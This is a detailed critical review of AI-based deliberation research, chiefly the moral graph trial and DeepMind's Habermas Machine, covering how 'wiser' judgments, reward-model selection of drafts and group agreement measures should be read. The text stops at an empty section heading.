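The organisers report that 89% of participants accepted where their value ended up, but they describe this figure in different ways. In the main text, they say that each participant saw her own value beside two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and that 89% then agreed their value was in a fair position.

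When the organisers refer back to this result in an appendix, they describe a different question. They say they asked people whose value had lost whether they endorsed the winning value over their own, and that in 89% of cases those people did. The abstract says 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their value wasn't voted the wisest. Edelman and colleagues later write that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair.

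Accepting a placement as fair mainly shows trust in the procedure, whereas endorsing another person's value over one's own would be evidence of convergence. A losing candidate, for example, can accept an election count without thinking that her opponent would do a better job. The main text gives the most detailed account of the question, so fair placement is the safer reading. The display may also have encouraged agreement, because participants whose value had a neighbour on each side saw it in a respectable middle position.

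The organisers rely on the stronger reading elsewhere. They cite the result as support for transitivity. They also argue that people might be able to check the moral reasoning of an AI more capable than they are, because participants endorsed values that others considered wiser than the participants' own. Agreement that a placement was fair is weak evidence for either conclusion.

In the part of the graph containing "Religious Adherence", the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. The organisers welcome this as a further step away from ideology. But the woman who inspired the original card had refused to encourage anyone to follow a false god, so a card about personal conscience is further from her view. She might have found the winning card wiser, or only thought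 its win fair because more people voted for it, but the paper does not report which.

Participants also picked cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own, which raises doubts about how much the context mattered. They left out most of the cards they saw, so they weren't approving everything. But the system drew its candidates partly from the cards that earlier participants had picked most often, which favours values with broad appeal. Adding a few cards that plainly don't fit the scenario would show whether participants were judging relevance or choosing whatever sounded good. This matters for the arrows because the definition makes "wiser" depend on the context, which would have little effect if broadly appealing values won everywhere.

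### Agreement between Republicans and Democrats

The institute's evidence for agreement across parties is the many cases it found in which a Republican who voted for value A and a Democrat who voted for value B each judged a third value, C, wiser than their own. The 2023 report and the paper don't give the rate at which this happened, and Edelman and colleagues don't add one when they present the trial as a case study two years later, so it's hard to know what "many" means. If the sample had 150 Republicans and 150 Democrats, for example, they would form 22,500 pairs, and the pattern would appear 225 times even if it held for only 1% of them. The pattern also doesn't require either person to judge the value that the other started with, since the Republican compares C with A and the Democrat compares C with B.

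The share of Republicans and of Democrats who said yes to each arrow would be more useful. The organisers could also compare pairs of participants from opposite parties with pairs from the same party. If two Republicans with different values accept a common third value no more often than a Republican and a Democrat do, party makes little difference to these judgments.

The rule for drawing arrows doesn't require support from both parties either. Some platforms use "bridging" formulas, which favour statements that opposing groups both endorse. The institute considers this unnecessary and calls its graph "a bridging result, but without any bridging math". It looked only for low overall disagreement. If 15 people voted on an arrow, perhaps five Democrats, five Republicans and five independents, it could win a majority without any Republican votes. The stricter filters would remove some of these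 arrows, but only if enough Republicans had objected.

The institute's own examples suggest that objections were rare because the choices weren't politically divisive. Participants agreed that it is better to help a confused person engage with their confusion than just follow their intuition. They also agreed that ChatGPT should help people find mentors or explore their options instead of giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and that helping them think critically about those viewpoints is better still. These are sensible judgments about how to advise someone, and a company could use them, but people can accept them all without changing their minds about abortion.

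### What became of the larger graph

In its 2023 report, the institute proposed a much larger test, with 100 cases in the graph instead of 3 and participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting them and running the models would cost $50,000. It would then train a version of ChatGPT on the graph and find out whether people preferred that version. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users liked it.

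The project then moved towards model-generated values. In *Wise AI*, a funding request, Klingefjord proposed to create synthetic data from the same theories of moral learning, fine-tune a model on it, and pay workers to evaluate the result. He promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. In his final report, he wrote only that the money had come from other sources and directed readers to the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter. An undated project list from the institute describes the work in progress as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". It also mentions proposals to use moral graphs in democratic disputes, including one about housing policy in San Francisco, for which the institute was still looking to support teams.

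In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to answer harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory questions. To create the training data, the institute used a chain of prompts to reason about each user's situation, identify what deserved attention in it, and write a suitable reply. The model marks which parts of its answers reflect which considerations, so users can inspect them. The institute also released the datasets, but no accompanying paper. The institute doesn't mention participants' votes in its description of the training, so the model shows that values in this format can guide a chatbot, but not that a public vote on which values are wiser produces a better chatbot.

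The global graph does not seem to have followed. No post title in the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter up to February 2026 announces one, and recent posts cover other subjects, such as markets after very powerful AI arrives.

*Full-Stack Alignment* includes the moral graph in a broader programme to align AI systems and institutions with what people value. Edelman and colleagues argue that a good representation of values should show when one value improves on another, which a list of preferences cannot do. They suggest that moral graphs might one day guide AI systems that act as democratic representatives and respond to new situations without polling the public each time. They leave open whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations.

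They also criticise systems that learn people's values from long conversations with an AI and store them as unstructured text, because it is hard to separate what users would say for themselves from suggestions they simply accept. The criticism also applies to transition stories, since participants accept or reject a move that GPT-4 has proposed and argued for.

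## Whether "wiser" measures more than preference

Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which of two values was wiser, rather than which they preferred, because they did not want votes on arbitrary preferences and believed that for most people the word "wisdom" suggests the right kind of comparison. That belief can be tested. If participants would have produced the same arrows when asked which value they preferred, the graph is an opinion poll in an unusual format, and agreement in it shows only that people prefer the same values.

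Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, the philosophers behind the definition of "wiser", give reasons to think that a judgment of improvement can go beyond preference, and they set a high standard for such a judgment.

### Taylor on moves that correct an error

Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, starts from the common belief that reason cannot settle moral disputes. In the abortion debate, his example of an apparent deadlock, one side finds it obvious that a foetus is not a person, the other finds it obvious that it is a human life, and neither can persuade the other. He thinks people give up on reason too early because they expect an argument to prove one position correct from premises nobody can reject. In his view, an argument can instead show that moving from one outlook to another is a gain, without proving that the new outlook is the final truth.

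Some of Taylor's examples come from science. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the barrel. Theories of inertia solved the puzzle by treating continued motion as normal, and they also explained why the earlier attempts had failed. Taylor thinks that in everyday life, people more often recognise a change of view as a gain because they can see which error it removed. In one example, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. Once he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he is sure that he loves her, and he trusts this later view because he knows which confusion he has cleared up.

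Taylor distinguishes preferences from moral goals. If he stops wanting a strawberry ice cream, he has made no mistake. But people who hold a moral goal would think that someone who stopped caring about it had become insensitive or worse.

By Taylor's standard, a participant who votes "wiser" should be able to identify a contradiction, a confusion or a neglected consideration in the old value that people who hold that value could not honestly deny. Finding the new value more attractive is not enough. Taylor also takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that if a change is a real gain, nobody could tell an equally plausible story in which the reverse change is the gain. Reversing a transition story therefore tests the value as well as GPT-4's writing. The discipline and curiosity cards might well fail this test, since a parent who relied on her son's enthusiasm could learn that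 he also needs steady habits. If readers accept both stories, each value neglects something that the other includes, so neither is wiser by this standard.

In Taylor's everyday examples, as he acknowledges, people judge changes in themselves. He extends the examples to arguments between people by imagining a friend who offers Joe an interpretation of Joe's feelings, which Joe can accept or reject. In a transition story, GPT-4 writes both the interpretation and the narrator who accepts it. The only person who could reject it is the reader, who may never have held the old value. The trial reduced this problem by choosing stories close to each participant's own value, but it didn't restrict voting to people who held the old value.

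Taylor's argument also supports less than the organisers need. Showing that C improves on A gives people who hold A a reason to adopt C, but it implies nothing about people who hold an unrelated value B. The argument therefore fits the individual arrows in a moral graph well, but it doesn't support a PageRank score that ranks A, B and C in a single order. Taylor also doesn't claim that every dispute can be settled, and he offers no solution to the one about abortion.

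### Chang on values that contain others

In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks how people can weigh considerations that seem to have no common measure. Suppose a hiring committee must choose between a philosopher who is more original and one who is clearer and knows more history. The committee can judge the first better overall, because originality, clarity and a sense of history are all parts of a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, which determines how much each counts.

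Chang proposes that most sound judgments of this kind rest on a comprehensive value, even when it has no name. She imagines two secretaries in 1950 who agree that one boss's demand for sexual favours is worse than another's crude jokes. They are comparing degrees of sexual harassment, although nobody yet calls it that. She denies that such judgments are just reports of a person's strongest preference, since someone can know what she wants most and still ask what she ought to want most.

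Chang distinguishes a real comprehensive value from an arbitrary mixture by asking whether anyone could be wrong about the weights. A person could invent weights for a corkscrew's usefulness, the beauty of an equation and the taste of sushi, but she couldn't get them wrong. By contrast, a committee member assessing philosophers who gave historical knowledge 90% of the marks would have misunderstood what makes a good philosopher. Likewise, a participant who votes for a card because it balances two older values should be able to recognise when someone has balanced them badly.

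Chang's idea fits the organisers' definition awkwardly. A wiser value is supposed to make the old one unnecessary, but a committee looking for philosophical talent still has to look for originality. The idea and the definition are compatible if the old value survives as part of the new one, but then the new card should mention it. "Igniting Curiosity" lists nothing from the discipline card, so it doesn't balance discipline with anything. If it is wiser, it must be wiser in Taylor's sense, by correcting a mistake.

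People can also agree on a comprehensive value without settling their dispute. Chang argues that two committee members can both be looking for philosophical talent and still disagree about how much originality counts. Similarly, a Republican and a Democrat might both vote for a card about caring for everyone a decision affects, but disagree about how much weight to give the unborn child.

A vote also cannot show that the voter had the comprehensive value in mind. Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, notes that a person may resolve a conflict correctly by relying on authority, without thinking of the value that makes the answer correct. Researchers would have to ask participants for their reasons. Chang also says that what holds a comprehensive value together remains a mystery, and she argues only that the theory deserves to be taken seriously.

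### How people judge changes in others

In a task that resembles the vote on transition stories, psychologists have asked participants to read about someone who has changed and then interpret the change. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe asked whether such changes revealed a person's true self, the deepest and most authentic part of who they are. One of their studies had 201 participants and used eight short descriptions of people who changed. Four changed in a direction that conservatives tend to favour, for example from atheism to religion, and four in a liberal direction, for example from sexism to a belief in equality. Participants were more inclined to see the true self in changes that matched their own politics, but the effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation in ratings that the analysis had not already attributed to other factors.

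Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and found a much larger effect, about 35% on the same measure. The average ratings on a nine-point scale were:

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

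Liberals and conservatives were 1.74 points apart on the conservative changes but 0.54 apart on the liberal ones. The choice of examples probably explains much of that difference. The liberal changes included a greedy person who became generous and someone who stopped vandalising abortion clinics, and most conservatives would welcome both. If the researchers had used only examples as uncontroversial as these, or as those in the moral graph, they would have found far less disagreement.

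Another of the original studies, with 130 participants, used changes most people would call clearly good or bad, such as treating ethnic minorities better or worse. In the replication, ratings averaged 6.81 for good changes and 5.23 for bad ones. So people broadly agreed about the true self when they shared a moral standard, and divided along political lines when they didn't. The ratings also correlated weakly with how well participants thought a change fitted social norms, at 0.10 to 0.30 in the political study.

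A true self differs from wisdom, since someone's deepest impulses may be foolish. The descriptions also gave no reasons for the changes, whereas a transition story explains what the narrator learned, and good reasons might narrow a political gap. Still, both questions appear to be about another person's development, and readers clearly relied partly on their own values to answer the one about the true self. If they answer "Did this person become wiser?" the same way, they are expressing their preferences indirectly. Researchers could test this by writing transition stories, with reasons, for the same eight changes.

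### What people agree on about wise people

If people in very different societies recognise the same individuals as wise, that might suggest they also share a standard for judging values. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) asked some 2,700 people to imagine up to ten individuals facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. These included a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a 12-year-old and the participant. Each participant compared one of them with the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring about others' feelings, and then rated how wise each person was.

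Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern in all eight cultural regions. One, which Rudnev and colleagues call reflective orientation, includes logical thinking, control of emotions and use of past experience. The other, socio-emotional awareness, includes care for others' feelings, attention to their perspectives and humility. Reflective orientation correlated more strongly with wisdom (0.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (0.23). When people seemed equally reflective, participants usually rated the more socio-emotionally aware ones as slightly less wise, except when reflection was high. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, though they saw the two as similarly reflective and the teacher as more caring.

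There was less agreement about who had which qualities. Participants in different regions agreed closely on how the individuals compared in reflective orientation, with an average correlation of 0.97, but less closely on socio-emotional awareness (0.81). The two dimensions were also much more strongly correlated in India (0.88) than in Morocco (0.33). The samples were not representative, and several consisted of university students, so these figures describe the participants better than their countries.

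People could agree completely about who is wise and still disagree about which values are wiser. The shared characteristics mostly concern how a person thinks and treats others, and people with opposite values can have all of them. A priest and a doctor at an abortion clinic may both reason carefully, stay calm and listen well, and then give the Christian girl opposite advice. The study compared regions, not political groups, so it doesn't show whether political opponents within one country would agree even on who is wise.

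This shared image of a wise person may also have influenced the moral graph. Readers might say that the narrator of the curiosity story became wiser because they admire the narrator's reflection, whatever value it led to. Some of the winning values also describe reflection, such as helping users think critically about different viewpoints. Asking which value is "wiser" may therefore measure agreement about what the word means, rather than preference or, as the organisers intended, agreement about which value corrects or includes another.

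### The missing comparison

The trial collected judgments of wisdom but not preferences between the same cards, so it can't show how the word "wiser" affected people's answers. A direct test would show everyone the same pairs of cards and randomly assign each person one of three questions: which value is wiser in this context, which they prefer, or which is closer to their own view. The last question would also show how far apart people were at the start.

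The invented results below show how the answers could differ. Each cell gives the percentage of Republicans, then Democrats, who choose the newer card.

| "Wiser" | "Prefer" | "Closer to your own view" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | The parties already agreed, and the wording made no difference |
| 45 / 75 | 45 / 75 | 45 / 75 | Each party judged wisdom by its own values |
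| 75 / 75 | 45 / 75 | 45 / 75 | Many Republicans called a value wiser that they neither held nor preferred |

Only the last row would show that "wiser" adds information about agreement between the parties. Even then, Republicans might have chosen the card that sounded more reflective, or the one they thought the researchers favoured.

Allowing participants to answer "neither" would help to establish whether they were judging wisdom or only stating a preference. By the organisers' definition, neither value is wiser in a pair such as igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, but a parent can still prefer one of them. People who apply the definition should therefore answer "neither" much more often when asked which value is wiser than when asked which they prefer. If the rates are similar, participants are probably treating the two questions as the same.

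An experiment should test the effect of the stories separately, because they could change the answers to all three questions. Some participants should see only the cards, some should also read a story about moving from the older value to the newer one, and some should also read a story about moving in the opposite direction.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the original trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% on a single pair of cards, researchers would need about 330 answers to each question. To detect that "wiser" narrows the gap between the parties by ten percentage points, they would need about four times as many, or 1,300 answers per question, split equally between Republicans and Democrats. Researchers could pool the answers from many pairs to estimate the average effect of the wording, but they would learn much less about any particular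 arrow.

Random assignment can't identify people who prefer the old value but consider the new one wiser, and they would be the clearest evidence that the two judgments differ. Researchers would have to ask the same person both questions, preferably in separate sessions so that she doesn't just repeat her first answer. They could then ask her what mistake the old value involved and show her explanation to people who still hold that value. Taylor's standard would require those people to recognise the mistake as their own.

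## Controlled experiments on AI-written group statements

Unlike the moral graph trial, Google DeepMind's experiments with the Habermas Machine tested some steps of the procedure separately. Participants also had a simpler task than judging which values are wiser, since they only had to say whether they personally agreed with a statement written for their group.

Tessler and colleagues describe the machine as a caucus mediator, meaning it deals with each person privately, then proposes a text that everyone might accept. Group members never talk to one another and see only the statements, which they know an algorithm wrote.

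### From private opinions to a group statement

A typical session brought together five UK residents for about an hour to consider three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or whether to privatise the National Health Service. Participants had five minutes to write their opinion on each question. Most gave reasons, and the average opinion was 65 words long.

A generative model then drafted 16 candidate statements. The reward model predicted how each person would rank them, and these predictions decided the simulated election. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the system repeated the whole procedure to give participants four statements to choose from.

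Participants rated and ranked these statements and chose one in a real election. Each person then wrote a private critique of the winner. The system used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised statements in the same way, and the group voted again. Finally, participants said whether they preferred the initial winner or the revised one.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that compares every pair of candidates. Under this method, nearly identical drafts don't split the vote. But the winner may not be a draft that everyone can accept, even when one exists. Suppose three of five members rank statement A first and the other two rank it last, while everyone ranks statement B first or second. A beats B, and every other draft, by three votes to two, so A wins even if two people strongly object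 to it.

The statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. These weights measure only which side a statement leans towards, so they can't show whether it kept the minority's reasons.

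### Training on earlier participants' ratings

Tessler and colleagues built both parts from Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from Google DeepMind. They collected training data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. They trained the generative model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, which participants were supposed to judge regardless of their own opinions. According to the explainer, the team trained the model in three rounds, each time on the best of its own earlier statements.

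The reward model learned from rankings. When a participant put statement A above statement B, the researchers treated this as one win for A and adjusted the model's scores to make such wins more probable. They used a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance is 50% if two statements have equal scores and 73% if A's score is one point higher. The scores depend on the person's written opinion, so the same statement can score well for one group member and badly for another.

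Because participants ranked statements by how much they agreed with them, the reward model learned to predict agreement. The developers therefore trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, so a high rating shows first of all that the training worked.

The design developed from an earlier system. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes that system and is by Bakker and colleagues, several of whom went on to build the Habermas Machine. The earlier system also chose the best of 16 drafts by predicted approval. Participants preferred its statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time, and it did significantly better than a version without the ranking step.

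The earlier system added up predicted approval scores under one of several rules instead of holding an election. In their 2026 essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues explain that these rules ranged from a utilitarian one, which counts everyone equally, to a Rawlsian one, which considers only the most dissatisfied member. The Rawlsian rule would favour statement B in the example above. The team later switched to rankings because adding scores assumes that one person's "strongly agree" means the same as another's, and because people could gain influence by exaggerating.

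Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some group members' opinions out when generating the statement. The excluded people were more likely to dissent, which suggests that participants would not endorse just any fluent and moderate text.

### The comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues tested how hard the task is by recruiting 75 groups of six, 439 people in all, and randomly choosing one member of each group as its mediator. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator. They preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

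Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than the mediators', with an odds ratio of 1.36. For example, if half of the ratings for the mediators' statements were "agree" or higher, about 58% of the ratings for the machine's would be. The difference was small, and many people preferred the statements written by amateur mediators.

The researchers taught these mediators how to write effective group statements and promised a bonus for each one the group preferred, which could raise their pay by up to about half. So the LessWrong explainer is wrong to call them untrained, but they were ordinary participants who had learned the task that day. The result is therefore weak evidence about professional mediators, who would also normally talk to the parties and ask questions.

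Length could also have explained the machine's lead. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and participants tended to rate longer statements higher. The machine still led in endorsement after the researchers controlled for length, but in the paper's main text they don't report this result for the 56% preference or the quality ratings.

A panel of 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the mediators' statements. They thought the mediators' statements were more likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage seems to have come mainly from better and more neutral writing, rather than from finding common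 ground that the mediators had missed.

Participants may also have trusted the machine too much. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a page from a philosophy research group, summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the study. They suggest participants may have seen the system as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method, which could have affected their ratings. Researchers could test for this by telling some participants that a machine's statement came from a person, and others that a person's statement came from a machine.

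### Which steps raise endorsement

The main experiments had 1,692 participants in 349 groups. In three samples, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. This margin was larger than the machine's lead over human mediators, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the statements' length.

People might have preferred the revised statements because they had just spent time improving them. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them to generate only some of the revised statements and generated the others without them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, although they had put the same effort into both kinds.

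This is some of the best evidence in the study. The two kinds of statement came from the same system at the same point in the session, so the difference must come from what people had written. This result and the earlier test that secretly excluded members show that participants read the statements closely enough to notice whether their own concerns were included.

Tessler and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each one contributed, a method called ablation. They compared four versions: the full system, one without the simulated election, one whose generative model had no special training, and one with neither. They report that the simulated election, which uses the reward model's predictions to choose between drafts, contributed more to high endorsement than the generative model's special training did.

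In one session reproduced in *habermas machine*, participants chose between statements about compulsory voting from all four versions. The full machine's statement won the first vote. It mostly opposed compulsory voting, while acknowledging that it might have benefits, and proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. After the critiques, a statement from the version without the simulated election won, although the revised statements were all very similar. One participant still disagreed with the majority at the end.

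Most members could accept the machine's proposal about turnout. It may have been a good idea, and a human mediator might well have offered it too. But the machine had invented it, unless the members already shared that view without realising it and all happened to leave it out.

### What choosing the best draft can do

A simplified calculation shows how much selection alone can raise endorsement. Suppose that a group would give the AI's drafts an average rating of 4.5 on a seven-point scale, halfway between "neutral" and "somewhat agree", and that the ratings of different drafts would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A draft picked at random would then have an expected rating of 4.5.

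The best of several drafts will usually score above average. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected size of this advantage. The best of 4 drafts is expected to score about 1.0 standard deviations above average, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 32 about 2.1.

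The machine has to choose before anyone has rated the drafts, so it can only pick the one that it predicts will do best. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, the expected gain is:

gain = r × (advantage of the best of N) × (standard deviation of the drafts)

The table gives the expected rating of the chosen draft for three levels of accuracy.

| Number of drafts | r = 0 (useless predictions) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 (perfect predictions) |
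|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

With 16 drafts and moderately accurate predictions (r = 0.5), the expected rating rises from 4.5 to 5.0, or "somewhat agree", even though nobody in the group has changed their mind or learned anything about the others. Doubling the drafts to 32 adds only 0.1 points, but raising r to 0.75 would add almost 0.3, which helps explain why the reward model matters so much.

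Unlike this example, the real system holds an election instead of averaging ratings, and nobody has published a value of r for group ratings that would fit the formula. The example understates the effect in one respect, because the four statements participants vote on from the full machine have each already won a simulated election. The group's initial statement is therefore the best of 64 drafts. The revised statement goes through both stages again.

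Selection could explain the machine's whole lead over the mediators. If people's liking for statements is normally distributed, a 56% preference corresponds to an average difference of only about 0.2 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 16 drafts with r at 0.5 gains about 0.9 standard deviations, but this is relative to the variation among the machine's own drafts, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Each mediator submitted one statement and could not test alternatives. A fairer comparison of writing ability would have 16 people each write a statement and use the reward model to choose between them.

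### An acceptable wording and a shared view

When a divided group endorses a statement selected from several drafts, its members' views are at least compatible enough for them to accept the same text, which they may not have known beforehand. Selection alone can't guarantee that result. If two people liked the drafts in exactly opposite orders, every draft would have the same average rating, and choosing between them would gain nothing. If no possible draft was acceptable to both, more searching would not help. People who have to agree on a contract, a treaty or a jury's verdict need a text they can all accept, so it is useful for them to know that one exists.

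People can accept the same statement without sharing a view. Suppose Ann wants to lower the voting age to 16 and Bob wants to keep it at 18. A mediator offers them this statement: "Young people deserve a real say in decisions that affect them, and any change to the voting age should go together with better civic education." Both can agree with it, because Ann reads it as support for a change once schools are ready and Bob reads it as a reason to wait. They might both rate it 6 out of 7 and still disagree about the voting age as much as before.

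A statement can also win support by describing the disagreement. Tessler and colleagues note that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions instead of a single view. Two people who disagree could both endorse an accurate summary of both their views. The researchers add that people may endorse a statement because it is the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", rather than because it fully matches their own view.

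The endorsement question partly addresses this concern because it was about whether participants personally agreed with the statement, not whether they found it fair. But they gave only one rating to a text of more than 100 words. Someone who agrees with four sentences and dislikes the fifth must still choose one number, and two people can choose the same number while disliking different sentences. Having participants rate each sentence, then answer yes or no to the original question, would show which parts the group shared.

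Another useful test would be to show each statement to a different group discussing the same question. If outsiders endorsed it as strongly as the people it was written for, the reason would probably be its generally agreeable language. If they endorsed it much less, the statement would reflect something specific to the first group. The results from secretly excluding members from the 2022 system suggest that outsiders' endorsement would differ somewhat, but they don't show by how much.

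Endorsement of a statement also can't show whether the system interpreted each participant's views correctly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that critics of the system repeatedly argue that participants should be able to trace, contest and reshape how it represents their contributions. In the experiments, participants could criticise the winning statement but couldn't see the rankings that the reward model had predicted for them. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people these predictions and letting them make corrections. They warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would misrepresent those people's preferences.

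Participants also stated their position on each question before and after the discussion. The study's evidence on whether anyone's view changed comes from those answers, not from endorsement of the statements.

### Newer models and related systems

Tessler and colleagues repeated their main endorsement result in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Endorsement was about as high as among participants recruited online. This makes it unlikely that the result depended on the kind of person who signs up for paid studies, but the same team ran the assembly with the same models and procedure.

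Nobody outside Google DeepMind seems to have repeated the full experiment with human participants and a newer model. The developers compared their reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024, on predicting how people would rank statements. According to *habermas machine*, Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model, which had about 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Gemini had no special training for the task, so the comparison shows the value of training on people's rankings, but not how well a current model would do with the same training.

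The closest independent test, reported in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), used perplexity instead of human judges to score statements from a version of the Habermas Machine run with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and lower scores counted as better. The score was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50, with no clear trend in between. When a different model calculated the scores, they were 12.20 with one draft and 12.82 with 50. A simpler selection method did better in every comparison.

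On this measure, choosing from more drafts didn't help, as the first column of the table above shows. The system may have predicted poorly, or it may have predicted well what people like, while perplexity measures something else. Without ratings from people, we can't tell which, so the test is only weak evidence against the original result. It does show that generating more drafts doesn't automatically help.

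*Supernotes* (2024) applies much the same design to Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts. A language model combines existing notes into many new drafts, a second model predicts how helpful a simulated jury of varied raters would find each one, and the system publishes the winner. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the feature, reports that contributors rated these notes significantly more helpful than the best ones written by people. The raters judged whether a note was useful, which they can agree on without sharing any political values. This result suggests that the design is a general way to write texts that varied audiences approve of.

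Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, had language models write compromises between two opposing views and asked 50 people how acceptable some of them were. The best method repeatedly scored a compromise's empathic similarity to each view and used the scores to improve it. It beat a standard method that has the model reason step by step before answering. The researchers then trained two smaller models on the resulting compromises so that these models could write similar ones without measuring similarity each time.

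Both projects support the Habermas Machine's central idea that feedback about how different people will react to a text makes it more acceptable to them, though neither is a replication. Language models have improved greatly since Chinchilla, so a newer one trained on the same kind of rankings would probably predict people's reactions more accurately. By the formula above, endorsement would then rise even if participants' opinions were just as far apart as in 2023. Researchers who want to compare agreement between groups, or within one group over time, will therefore have to use the same system each time.

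## Whether participants' own views moved

Tessler and colleagues checked whether participants' opinions changed by comparing how much they agreed with a short position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high", before the first discussion and after the last.

In a survey at the end of each discussion, participants said in two thirds of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. In 60% of cases they said their view had not changed, and in 30% that it had moved closer to the group's. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants preferred the group's statement to their own while reporting no change of view. The statement may have given them better words for what they already thought, or added points they were happy to accept.

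### The group agreement index

To measure movement within a group, Tessler and colleagues calculated the difference between the percentage of members who agreed with the position, to any degree, and the percentage who disagreed. They call this group agreement. If 80% agree and 20% disagree, group agreement is 60 points. An evenly split group scores 0 and a unanimous one scores 100.

Group agreement rose in all three main samples, by averages of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. In the first sample, all members of a group were on the same side 22.8% of the time before the session and 38.6% afterwards.

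In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side raises the index by 40 points. An average gain of 8 points would result if one person switched in every five discussions and the other 24 people did not. Most participants therefore finished on the side where they began.

The index records which side of the midpoint people are on, but not how far apart they are. Suppose four members answer 5 on a seven-point scale and the fifth answers 3. If all five go up by two points, the gap is still 2, but the index rises from 60 to 100 because the fifth member has crossed the midpoint. If instead the four start at 7 and come down to 5 while the fifth stays at 3, the gap halves but the index stays at 60. A higher index therefore doesn't establish convergence in the strict sense, which requires the gap to shrink.

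Tessler and colleagues also found that the more strongly a participant endorsed the final statement, the more her later rating reflected what the other members had thought at the start. They suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But endorsement was not randomly assigned, so people who were already moving toward the group's view may simply have liked the statement more.

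### Whether the mediator made the difference

The team also tested whether reading other people's opinions was enough to raise agreement. They recruited a further 372 people in 75 groups, who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement within these groups fell by half a point, well within the range of chance. Because these participants also answered twice without agreeing more, the rise in the main samples is unlikely to have come from extreme answers softening the second time.

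However, the comparison groups not only lacked a mediator but also wrote no critiques, so they spent less effort going over each question. The experiment with human mediators had no critiques either, yet Tessler and colleagues found that views converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement to the machine's. Critiques therefore don't seem to be necessary for people's views to move.

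The same finding suggests that much of the effect comes from the procedure of hearing from each person privately and then writing a text for all of them. Tessler and colleagues draw that conclusion tentatively, while the explainer *habermas machine* states more firmly that the machine did about as well as human mediators at increasing agreement.

The evidence for this is limited because the analysis was exploratory and covers only the rounds that human mediators won, which leaves out their weaker statements. Everyone in those rounds had also read a statement from the machine, which could have changed their views too. A cleaner test would give each group one mediator, human or machine, and compare all the groups. Even then, participants who had just read a text presented as their group's opinion might guess that they were supposed to agree with it.

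### Minority views in the text and in the group

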